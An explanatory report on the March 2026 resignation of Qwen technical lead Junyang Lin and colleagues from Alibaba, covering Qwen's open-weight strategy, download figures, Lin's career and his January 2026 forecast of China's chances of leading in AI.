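# The March 2026 departure of Junyang Lin and other core Qwen researchers from Alibaba

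## What is Qwen, and what happened to its team in March 2026?

Qwen is the Chinese company Alibaba's family of AI models. Its technical lead, Junyang Lin, resigned on 3 March 2026 and announced it on X just after midnight Beijing time on 4 March. Bowen Yu, who ran the later stages of Qwen's training, resigned on 4 March, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Binyuan Hui, who worked on coding models, had left in January. On 5 March Alibaba confirmed Lin's departure in a letter to staff and set up an executive task force to speed up model development.

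### Alibaba and the place of the Qwen team

Alibaba is best known for online shopping. It owns the Taobao and Tmall marketplaces, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 284.8 billion yuan (about $40.7 billion), according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). The Chinese e-commerce segment had revenue of 159.3 billion yuan, and the cloud segment had 43.3 billion. The cloud segment rents computing power and software to other companies. Its revenue rose 36% in a year, while the whole group's rose 2%. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AI one of the company's primary growth engines.

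The name "Qwen" comes from Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name under which Alibaba launched its models in April 2023. It refers to both the models and the team that builds them. Since November 2025 it has also been the name of a consumer chatbot, the Qwen app. Shortly before Lin resigned, Alibaba put all its AI work under the Qwen brand. Lin and the colleagues who left with him built models. A separate unit, the Qwen Consumer Business Group, operates the app, which runs on the team's models.

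Their team belonged to Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research unit. Alibaba created the lab in late 2022, when it moved language and vision researchers from its research institute, DAMO Academy, into Alibaba Cloud, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). In early March 2026 the head of the lab was Jingren Zhou, who was also chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Lin reported to Zhou. Above Zhou was Eddie Wu, chief executive of both Alibaba Group and Alibaba Cloud, as Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English version of an April 2025 interview with Zhou, described him. So a single layer of management separated Lin from the head of the whole company. (Chinese outlets put the family name first and often use Chinese given names, so Lin also appears as Lin Junyang and Eddie Wu as Wu Yongming.)

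The Qwen team was small for a company of Alibaba's size. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, an English version of a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, put the core Qwen team at slightly more than 100 people and the whole of Tongyi Lab at a few hundred. The lab also had other model teams, including Wan, which makes image and video generators. 36Kr and another Chinese outlet, LatePost, reported that the lab planned to divide the Qwen team by stage of training and by type of data.

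### How a model is made, and what "open" means

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model's output is good. The largest model in the Qwen3.5 series, released in February 2026, has 397 billion parameters, according to Qwen's model card. It uses only 17 billion of them at each step, because most of its layers contain 512 small sub-networks ("experts") and the model sends each fragment of text through eleven of them. This reduces computation but not the size of the file. The developer and blogger Simon Willison listed the file at 807 gigabytes and the series' 2-billion-parameter model at 4.57 gigabytes in Willison (2026), *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, which is a little over two bytes per parameter for both.

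A model's size largely determines who can run it. For Qwen3, the previous generation, Zhou recommended models with 4 billion parameters for phones and 8 billion for personal computers and cars. He said businesses liked the 32-billion-parameter model best.

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, a model processes enormous amounts of text and other data and learns to predict what comes next. Zhou explained that a pre-trained model can adapt to many tasks, whereas older systems needed labelled data for each one, so a system that recognised faces was of little use for recognising other objects. After pre-training alone, a model only continues text, so it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train it on examples of good responses and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens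 the behaviour that scored well. Qwen3's post-training taught a single model both to reply at once and to reason through a problem first. Developers also use this phase to train models to act as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools.

A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. Qwen3.5 accepts images and video. One example on its model card pairs a video of a tomb with a question about how many porcelain jars were in the niches of the main chamber.

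Most Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, or weights, and run them. With a closed model, the customer can only send questions to the owner's computers and get answers back. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models that the team released on 2 March, is a 19.3-gigabyte download on Qwen's public page, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, a statistical study of who uses open models, consider "open-weight" more precise than "open source", the term people often use, because the weights may be public while the licence is restrictive or the maker has said little about how it trained the model.

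A company that downloads the weights can also change them by training the model further on its own data. Developers call this fine-tuning, and the result is a derivative model. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), a translation of reporting by LatePost and 36Kr, names the coding-tool company Cursor among the businesses that have built on Qwen this way, and reports that many Chinese robotics companies use Qwen's multimodal models as a base.

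### Why Alibaba gives models away

Training these models is expensive, but Alibaba, a listed company, releases them for free. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, gave the official reason at a summit in Dubai, summarised in Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026). He argued that companies that only make models have trouble earning money from free ones, while Alibaba also owns a cloud business and can charge people for the computers on which they train and run those models.

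A start-up that wants a customer-service bot might download a small Qwen model for free and test it on its own machines. If the model works and customers arrive, the start-up will need far more computing power than it owns. It can run the model on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) rented from Alibaba Cloud, or it can leave the engineering to Alibaba and pay for what it uses. For customers who choose the second option, Alibaba Cloud sells access to Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version of the free 397-billion-parameter model, with built-in tools and room for a million tokens (fragments of words) of input.

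Zhou, whom Caixin's sources credited with setting the open-source strategy, gave further reasons for it in the 2025 interview. He said businesses can try an open model without hesitation because it is free, and outside developers send back improvements and complaints. He also thought open technology would catch up with closed technology anyway, as he believed the Android phone system had, so staying closed was riskier. Cheng's account supports the point about feedback, since users reacted quickly to early releases and the team used their reactions in the next round of training.

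The weak point is turning free users into paying customers, because the start-up can run the same file on a competitor's servers. *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, published by the Financial Times in April 2026, reported that Alibaba still earned most of its AI-related cloud revenue from renting out GPUs, while charging for the use of models brought in only a small share at low margins. GPU rental is roughly what Tsai described, but customers can rent GPUs to run anybody's model, so the revenue is a poor measure of what Qwen contributes. Cheng concluded that the financial value of open release was difficult to measure. LatePost reported that some people inside Alibaba suspected free models might reduce sales of paid access.

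### How widely developers used Qwen

There is much stronger evidence that Qwen is popular than that it is profitable. Most of the evidence for its popularity comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which publishes download counts and lets developers record which model they started from. Alibaba also issues its own totals, some of which the state newspaper China Daily (2026) reported in January. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives the platform's own count, and Lambert and Brand provide an independent one.

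| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 300 million downloads, over 100,000 derivatives, over 200 models released | Pandaily |
| Mid-2025 | Over 113,000 models built on Qwen | Hugging Face |
| September 2025 | 325.4 million downloads, just ahead of Meta's Llama family (323.7 million) | Lambert and Brand |
| 20 January 2026 | Nearly 400 models released, over 180,000 derivatives | China Daily |
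| 21 January 2026 | Over 1 billion downloads from Hugging Face | Alibaba |
| 6 February 2026 | Over 200,000 derivatives | Alibaba |
| 1 March 2026 | 942.1 million downloads | Lambert and Brand |
| Early March 2026 | Over 400 models released | Cheng |

The rows do not quite agree, and the independent download total for March is lower than Alibaba's for January. Differences in definition probably explain much of this. Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 prominent models that produce text, leave out image generators and some other types, and removed suspicious spikes from their older data. Counts of derivatives depend even more on definition. In mid-2025 Hugging Face found 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base but more than 200,000 that carried a Qwen tag. Company and platform figures still differed in August 2026, when Alibaba claimed over 300,000 derivatives and Hugging Face counted 151,448,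 according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. The lower figures are safer to use, and Qwen still ranks first by them.

Downloads are also a crude measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds to the total each time, while a large company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people is counted once. Both effects probably favour Qwen, whose small models are especially popular. In February 2026, six of the smaller Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times in total, about as many times as everything six rival organisations had published.

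Even so, Qwen's lead was very large, with 153.6 million downloads in February against 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. February favored Qwen because Qwen3.5 had just come out, but Qwen had also beaten the other eight combined in December, by 87.5 million to 61.3 million. Of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand recorded in February, 69% started from a Qwen model. That share is arguably the strongest evidence of the lead, because making a derivative requires someone to choose a base model, train it further and upload the result, while downloads can be automated.

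Qwen was less dominant where developers pay by the token. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the traffic to open models in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Qwen's strength was as a model that people downloaded and built on. That kind of use spreads Qwen's influence but is the least likely to earn Alibaba money.

### How the story is known

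Lin's post on X read "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." and gave no reason for leaving. Hui wrote "bye qwen, me too", and Kaixin Li, a contributor to Qwen3.5, also posted a farewell, according to *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026). Alibaba at first made no public statement, and neither the company nor Lin immediately answered questions from Reuters, according to *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* (Pan and Chen).

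The main company document is Alibaba's staff letter of 5 March. According to Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026), the letter confirmed Lin's departure, announced the task force and kept Zhou as head of Tongyi Lab. Li's China Daily article on the same letter, *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up* (2026), translated the task force's name as "foundation model support group", which is why it has two names in English. The Information, an American technology publication, also covered the departure and the task force.

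Almost everything about motives and internal disagreements comes from news reports. LatePost and 36Kr published the most detailed accounts, and Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, published another. All three relied heavily on unnamed employees and other insiders. Many English-language readers got this reporting second-hand, through translations or summaries such as TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026), which attributes the resignation to "people familiar with the matter" and credits LatePost.

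The reported role of a new hire from Google changed as the news spread. LatePost reported that Hao Zhou, a researcher newly arrived from Google DeepMind, would take over Bowen Yu's post-training work. 36Kr reported that Zhou's formal role was still under discussion. On the same day Willison, working from English-language posts and a machine translation of 36Kr, wrote that Alibaba seemed to have put a new hire from Google's Gemini team in charge of all of Qwen, but said he had not confirmed it.

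## Who is Junyang Lin, and what did he do at Alibaba?

Junyang Lin studied languages before moving into AI. According to Caixin, he took a first degree in English, then studied foreign and applied linguistics at Peking University, where he moved towards computing. *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he joined DAMO Academy in 2019 with a master's degree in linguistics. On GitHub, Lin listed the linguistics degree as a "fun fact" and added that he loved learning to speak different languages.

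Lin started as an algorithm engineer, working on language software for search and recommendations. One early project, KOBE, wrote product descriptions for Taobao. It combined a product's attributes with information about the intended audience and outside knowledge, so it could describe the same item differently to different shoppers, according to *Junyang Lin*, a speaker biography from the developer conference AI Engineer.

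### The early papers on images and text

By 2021 researchers had trained many models on pictures with English captions. Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) wrote in *M6* that Chinese lacked such data and models, and they built both. They collected 60.5 million images and 292 gigabytes of text from encyclopedias, forums, web pages and shopping sites.

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, so the M6 team had to turn each picture into a sequence. Most earlier systems ran an object detector and passed on a list of what it found. But when the team ran a detector on a million shopping images, it found fewer than five objects in over 90% of them, which gave a model little to learn from. So they cut each image into patches, converted each patch into numbers with an image-recognition network, and put the results in one sequence with the words. In training, the model had to restore deleted stretches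 of text, with or without the picture, or write a caption from the picture alone.

The team built versions with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The larger one used a mixture of experts, the same general design as Qwen3.5, and reached similar accuracy in a half to a third of the training time. On questions about images, human judges marked 74.7% of the 10-billion-parameter model's answers correct, against 66.8% for a simpler model the team built for comparison. The test used a sample of only 200.

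Lin is listed first among the paper's 25 authors, but he shares equal credit with Rui Men and An Yang, according to a note in the paper. The corresponding authors, usually the senior people on a project, were Jie Tang of Tsinghua University and Hongxia Yang of Alibaba. So Lin was probably one of the three people who did most of the work, but not the person in charge.

Models of the time usually needed an extra component for each new task, such as one for captions and another for locating objects. M6's successor, *OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), removed these components by treating every task as a written instruction followed by a sequence of tokens. Its single vocabulary covered pieces of words, pieces of images and positions in a picture. To find an object, for example, the model received the picture and a question about which region matched a phrase, and output four position tokens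 that marked the corners of a box. To check a caption, it output "Yes" or "No".

OFA scored 82.0 on a standard test of questions about images, compared with 80.3 for SimVLM and 80.4 for Florence, two competing models. It was trained on 20 million image-text pairs, compared with 1.8 billion for SimVLM and 900 million for Florence, though it was also trained on plain text and labelled pictures. Lin was fourth of ten authors, and the corresponding author was Chang Zhou, a more senior researcher who became important in Qwen's early history.

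Later in 2022 the group adapted CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches pictures with descriptions, for Chinese. Machine-translating the descriptions worked badly, and training from scratch would have needed more good data than the group had. *Chinese CLIP* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) therefore started from OpenAI's trained image network and an existing Chinese text network. The group first froze the image network and trained the text network to match its output. They then trained both on about 200 million picture-description pairs, because the image network also had to learn what pictures on Chinese websites look like.

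The test used Chinese shopping searches and measured how often the right picture appeared near the top of the results. Without further training, the large Chinese CLIP model averaged 74.1%, against 69.5% and 63.2% for two earlier Chinese models of the same design. Lin was the third of seven authors and one of four whose email addresses appear on the paper.

### The Qwen technical reports

Eight of the ten people who wrote OFA also wrote the first Qwen report, which came out in September 2023. So although Qwen is mainly a family of language models, it came largely from people who had worked on images and text together.

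In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) released versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to give developers capable models they could afford to run. They added common Chinese characters and words to an existing English-centred vocabulary, so that Chinese text took fewer tokens and cost less to process. After pre-training, they fine-tuned the models on examples of good conversations. They also trained a "reward model" to imitate human preferences and used its scores for reinforcement learning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.3. Meta's Llama 2 scored 55.0 at 13 billion parameters and 69.8 at 70 billion. Qwen was still behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

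For the next models, Qwen2.5, the team concentrated on training data. Qwen2 models graded the candidate text and sorted it by subject, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The team then cut back on e-commerce, social media and entertainment, which are over-represented on the web and full of repetitive or machine-written text, and added more science and technology. Older models also wrote new training material, especially in mathematics and code.

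Post-training used more than a million worked examples and then two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first round used answers prepared in advance to train skills, such as reasoning, that are hard for a reward model to score accurately. In the second, a reward model scored newly generated answers for qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness. The 72-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a Llama 3 model more than five times its size.

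Before Qwen3 combined quick answers and longer reasoning, users had to switch between a chat model and a separate reasoning model. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four steps of post-training. The team first trained the model on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Next they mixed in examples without visible reasoning, so the model learned to do both, and finished with reinforcement learning on general tasks. Users can set a "thinking budget", a cap on how many tokens the model uses for reasoning before it answers.

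The smaller Qwen3 models learned by imitating the larger ones, which worked better than reinforcement learning and took less computation. The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Before post-training, it beat the corresponding version of DeepSeek-V3 on 14 of 15 tests with about a third of the parameters. The team used one of its vision models to extract text from PDFs for the training data, so the multimodal work also helped the language models.

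| Series | Report | Pre-training data | Downloadable sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | September 2023 | Up to 3 trillion tokens | 7 and 14 billion parameters |
| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | 18 trillion tokens | Seven, from 0.5 to 72 billion |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion tokens | Eight, from 0.6 to 235 billion |

Lin is an author of all three reports, but his place in the author lists doesn't indicate what he did, because the lists are alphabetical. The first is ordered by surname, and the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 lists are ordered by given name. Lin comes straight after his manager, Jingren Zhou, in the Qwen3 list only because "Junyang" follows "Jingren". *Technical Report* (2025), a paper on the programming language Q, gives the full Qwen2.5 list in its references.

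Lin's page on dblp, a database of computer-science publications, lists 144 preprints by the end of January 2026. Twelve are from that month, on subjects including speech, code, planning and image search, and Lin is the last author on seven of them. In this field, the last place usually goes to the senior researcher who directed the work. Probably nobody could contribute closely to twelve papers in a month, so the list is better evidence of how much Lin supervised than of what he invented himself.

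### When did Lin take charge?

Accounts of Lin's promotion conflict. Cheng wrote that Lin took over the team in 2022, after Chang Zhou, the former head of Qwen technology, left. Caixin also reports that Lin was appointed head of the Qwen project in 2022, but it says Zhou left in 2024. Other accounts date Lin's leadership from April 2023, when Alibaba launched Tongyi Qianwen.

Chang Zhou can't have left in 2022. The September 2023 report lists as its contact an Alibaba email address that Wang and colleagues had printed as his, so he was still the contact for the team's main publication. Cheng also credits him with helping to shape Alibaba's open-release decisions in 2023.

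The 2024 date is less certain than the 2023 one because it comes from AI-generated summaries on Caixin's pages, one of which puts Lin's resignation in both March 2024 and March 2025. Still, the summaries of two Caixin articles give the same date for Chang Zhou's departure, and that date is consistent with the email address.

Lin most likely took charge of the Qwen project in late 2022, when Alibaba formed Tongyi Lab and Chang Zhou was still the senior technical figure for large models, and became the clear technical head after Zhou left in 2024. April 2023, which some accounts give as the start of Lin's job, is probably just Qwen's launch date. It remains unclear how the two men divided the work while both were there.

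Qwen had already lost one technical head to a competitor about two years before Lin resigned. Chang Zhou left for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lead work on images and video for its Doubao models. Alibaba then took him to arbitration over a non-compete agreement, according to Caixin.

In 2025 Alibaba promoted Lin to P10, one of its highest technical ranks. He turned 32 that year, and Zhang reported that he was the youngest person to reach the rank.

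### Who was behind the open releases?

Qwen's reputation abroad rests on its free models. The policy of releasing them was more likely to continue after Lin left if it came from his superiors than if it was mainly his idea.

According to Cheng, several former members of Alibaba's model team told 36Kr that large Chinese technology companies were debating in 2023 whether to release their models, and how far to go. They said Alibaba committed early to releasing its models because leaders including Chang Zhou and Lin pushed for it and carried it out. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* says Tongyi Qianwen began as a closed product and Qwen as a side project that broke through from late 2023, which also fits a bottom-up start.

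Insiders who spoke to Caixin described Lin as a prominent technical leader but credited Jingren Zhou with the strategy. They spoke just after the resignation, when it suited Alibaba to show that open release didn't depend on one man. But Pandaily had presented Jingren Zhou as Qwen's strategist, and open source as essential to his plans, almost a year earlier, so his support for the policy wasn't invented after Lin resigned.

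Both accounts could well be true. Jingren Zhou ran the lab, so a release on this scale needed at least his consent, and he defended the policy in public. Lin and Chang Zhou ran the technical work and could argue for open release and make it succeed. No public document shows who proposed it first. Even 36Kr credits Chang Zhou along with Lin, so it seems wrong to call open release Lin's policy alone.

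Lin has a stronger claim to credit for how the models were released. His AI Engineer speaker biography credits him with championing many model sizes, permissive licences, compressed versions for weaker machines, and compatibility with the software developers already used. The releases fit that description, though a speaker biography is bound to be flattering. Qwen2.5 came in seven sizes with compressed versions, and to suit people with limited hardware, the team brought back three sizes it had left out of Qwen2. The licences also became more permissive. Two of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes had more restrictive terms than Apache 2.0, but every Qwen3 model used Apache 2.0.

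### Lin as a manager and public face

Members of the Qwen team told 36Kr that Lin's leadership was a central reason for the team's progress, particularly as it had fewer resources than some competitors. According to Cheng, many colleagues saw him as the team's spiritual leader. These comments were made in the initial shock of his resignation, and the published accounts contain little about how he ran the team day to day.

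They do show that Lin wanted researchers in different specialities to work closely together, which became important in the dispute over the team's reorganisation. The team proposed a merger with Wan, the lab's image and video group, and when that didn't happen, it built its own image generator, Qwen-Image. Lin also seems to have relied on people who grew up with the project. Zhang reported that Lin, Bowen Yu and Binyuan Hui joined Alibaba straight from university and worked on the early training of Qwen. Lin was still posting recruitment messages in late February 2026. After he resigned, he told colleagues in a private post to carry on as usual.

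To developers outside China, Lin was the most visible member of the Qwen team, much more so than Jingren Zhou. Willison, who writes for that audience, called him the lead researcher on Qwen and key to its open-weight releases from 2024 onwards. Lin used the English name Justin and, on GitHub, called himself the "core maintainer" of the Qwen team and told people to contact him on X. He also promoted OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent later renamed OpenHands, and described himself as its "evangelist". He and Hui co-authored the OpenHands paper, according to dblp. In 2025 he spoke at the AI Engineer World's Fair about training models through reinforcement learning and extended interaction with their surroundings.

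After leaving Alibaba and before announcing his company, Pragmatik Labs, Lin put up a personal website that described him as an independent researcher. He selected six works for it, all from 2025. They include the Qwen3 report, a coding agent, an image generator and a new reinforcement learning method, but none of the early papers on images and text. He wrote there that useful intelligence depends on designing architectures, environments and training pipelines together, as well as on model size.

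## What did Lin say in January 2026 about China's chances of overtaking US labs?

On 10 January 2026, less than eight weeks before he resigned, Lin told a summit in Beijing that there was at most about a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. He thought even 20% was optimistic. His main reason was computing power. American labs had far more and could use much of it for research, while Chinese labs needed most of theirs to serve customers.

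### The summit and the question

Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing start-up also known as Z.ai, hosted the summit, AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, an abridged translation of the transcript. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who founded Zhipu and had worked with Lin on M6, convened it. Lin gave a talk called "Towards a Generalist Agent" and then joined a panel with Tang, Qiang Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Shunyu Yao, a former OpenAI researcher who had recently joined Tencent and took part remotely.

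The moderator, Guangmi Li, ended by asking how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's most advanced AI company in three to five years, and what China still needed to get there. Lin called this a dangerous question because speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water. He gave his reasons first and offered a number only when Li pressed him.

Lin put the chance at 20% in ChinaTalk's translation and in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, and at "about 20%" in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). Liu quoted him as saying "Below 20 percent" in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. All four versions include the remark about optimism, so "20% or less" is a safe reading.

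Some news reports changed the meaning of Lin's estimate more than the number. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, described it as the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs, but Li had asked only who would lead, not how. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed the estimate to researchers from several companies, but in the translated transcripts only Lin gave a number, and Yao thought the probability was quite high.

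### Why Lin put the odds so low

Lin said that US compute might exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude, or 10 to 100 times. He offered this as an impression and gave no source. It is plausible given estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which imply that OpenAI used about 14 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Alibaba used for the largest open Qwen3 model, and that xAI used about 100 times as much for Grok 4. Against Qwen3-Max, a bigger model that Alibaba kept closed, the ratios fall to about 4 and 33. These comparisons are rough because Epoch AI labels several of the figures speculative, and the compute used for a single training run doesn't measure a company's total supply.

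Lin then said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, whereas Chinese labs used the vast majority of theirs for "delivery", the work of supplying models to customers.

Suppose, for example, that an American lab has 1,000 chips and a Chinese lab has 100 of the same chips. The American lab uses half of its chips, or 500, for research. The Chinese lab needs 90 to serve its customers, which leaves 10 for research. The American lab has 10 times as many chips in total but 50 times as many for research. The research gap equals the gap in total compute multiplied by the American lab's research share divided by the Chinese lab's, or 10 × (50% ÷ 10%) = 50. If the American lab had 100 times as many chips in total, the same shares would give it 500 times as many for research.

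When a lab serves customers first, modest changes in demand or chip supply can also have a large effect on research. If demand at the invented Chinese lab rises by a tenth, customers need 99 chips and research drops from 10 chips to one. If the lab instead gets 20 more chips while demand stays the same, research gets 30. A popular product can therefore slow a lab's research, at least until the revenue pays for more chips.

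Lin was answering a question about Chinese AI in general. Accounts of his resignation also describe a compute shortage at Qwen, but his January answer isn't evidence that he was planning to leave.

### Agents and self-directed learning

Lin's other answers suggest what research he had in mind. He thought reinforcement learning was still at an early stage and that labs had yet to apply it with nearly as much compute as it could use. He expected the next step to be self-directed learning, in which a model keeps improving through its own activity. He also wanted models to have more initiative. Today a person has to prompt a model, but in future its surroundings might prompt it, and the model would decide what to do.

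He expected users to give such an agent a general task and let it work for a long time, choosing its own steps and learning as it went. That would require a very capable model, so he argued that building a foundation model would become essentially the same as building a product. He also wanted agents to work outside computers. In drug development, AI can make predictions, but people still run the lab experiments that test them. An agent that directed robots could run the experiments and learn from the results. Lin thought some long computer-based tasks might be possible within the year, and that combining agents with robots would become interesting over the next three to five years.

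Most of this needs a lot of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and an agent working for hours produces far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. If Lin was right about where AI was going, the shortage he described would probably matter more over time.

He was less excited about AI research that runs itself. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported his prediction that "AI training AI" would become a reality. On the panel, he suggested that this might not need much self-directed learning because training could become a standardised process. He also suggested that understanding users was more important. He thought memory features were at least a year from feeling human, since they mostly just recalled past events.

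Lin also worried about the safety of models that act on their own initiative. He was more concerned that they would do something wrong than that they would say something wrong, and he compared training them to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities.

### His case for optimism

Lin thought scarcity could help Chinese labs. He said poor labs have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, while rich labs have little incentive to do so and waste GPUs on models that turn out not to be useful.

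He had given a good example in his talk earlier that day, although he was explaining why Qwen releases small models. In 2023 the team didn't have enough compute to run every pre-training experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. Lin considered the small model almost unusable. A junior colleague argued for releasing it anyway, because many students lacked the GPUs for anything larger and needed to finish their degrees. Phone makers later asked for a size in between. The shortage of compute therefore led, partly by accident, to the range of small models that became one of Qwen's strengths.

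He had greater hopes for designing models and chips together. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether large models would still be multimodal in three years, and whether they would still be Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The team asked because a new chip took three years to produce. Lin replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Both answers turned out to be yes, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder. He wondered whether the opportunity would come again. On the same schedule, though, a chip begun in January 2026 would be ready only in early 2029, when his forecast period starts.

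Finally, Lin hoped people would take more risks. Wealthy Americans had backed early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and he believed wealthy Chinese people would have chosen something safer. But many members of his team were born after 2000, and he found younger people more daring. He still thought the chance of a Chinese breakthrough was small. He added that he could accept not having the world's strongest model if his models were useful to society.

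### What Tang and Yao thought

Tang was gloomier about the present. He warned that the success of Chinese open models might have given people the wrong impression, and that the gap with the US might still be widening because most American models were closed. eWeek quoted him pointing to models that US companies had not released at all. This is a fair objection to public rankings, which can only include models that outsiders can test, but it is very hard to check, and Tang gave no measurements. He was more hopeful about younger researchers, and suggested that the government could help give people like Lin more time for creative work and less for delivery.

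Yao was optimistic because of China's record in manufacturing and electric vehicles. He argued that once someone has shown that a thing can be done, Chinese companies copy it quickly and often improve on it. He thought that to lead, China would need to solve its chip problem, above all by making its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. It would also need better chip software and business customers, at home or abroad, who are willing to pay.

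Yao thought the most important condition was having enough people willing to try things that might not work. He said researchers in China preferred safer problems such as pre-training, which others had already shown to be possible, over open ones such as long-term memory. He also thought Chinese labs cared too much about leaderboards. Asked which company was most likely to lead the next big change in AI methods, he named OpenAI.

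Despite their different answers, Yao and Lin both thought Chinese labs were good at following and less likely to go first. They differed mainly on whether following quickly could be enough. It might be if frontier progress slows, since a follower can then catch up with a leader that has run out of easy improvements. Wallstreetcn described diminishing returns from larger models as one of China's main opportunities. If progress stays fast, a follower can copy every advance and still remain months behind.

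### How the forecast looked by late 2026

Lin's forecast covers January 2029 to January 2031, so it is too early to say whether he was right. Even a Chinese lead in 2030 wouldn't prove him wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But we can still ask whether Chinese labs were catching up.

When Lin spoke, American companies had built every model at the frontier since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, and the gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

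Researchers later measured the gap in different ways. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, looked for the American model that a Chinese one matched and counted the months between their releases. It did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and again in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) summarised a similar comparison on hacking tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Others compared test scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's estimate, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported one by Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a later figure.

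| Published | What was compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Top Chinese and US models | 2.7% | Caixin Global |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months | Import AI |
| July 2026 | Chinese and US models in June | 6%, down from 9% in May | ChinaTechNews |
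| October 2026 | Top Chinese and US models | About 3% | China Daily |

A gap of 3% is compatible with a gap of six or eight months because almost every good model gets nearly full marks on easy tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of school mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrote programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

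CAISI allows for this by estimating both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. Every 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would solve more than 90% of tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. The tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report put its model only about two months behind. CAISI also has a stake in the comparison, as part of the US government, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more convincing.

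GLM-5.2 is another reason to be wary of rankings. According to ChinaTechNews, it topped a global ranking for coding by agents, but it scored 42% on CAISI's private programming test, again far below GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and did better at hacking, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still found it far behind the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

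The gap probably narrowed in the first half of 2026. On hacking tasks, for instance, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The narrowing is evidence against Tang's suspicion, at least for models that outsiders could test. But a lag of four to eight months is within the range Epoch AI had already recorded, and no Chinese company was ahead overall in any of these comparisons.

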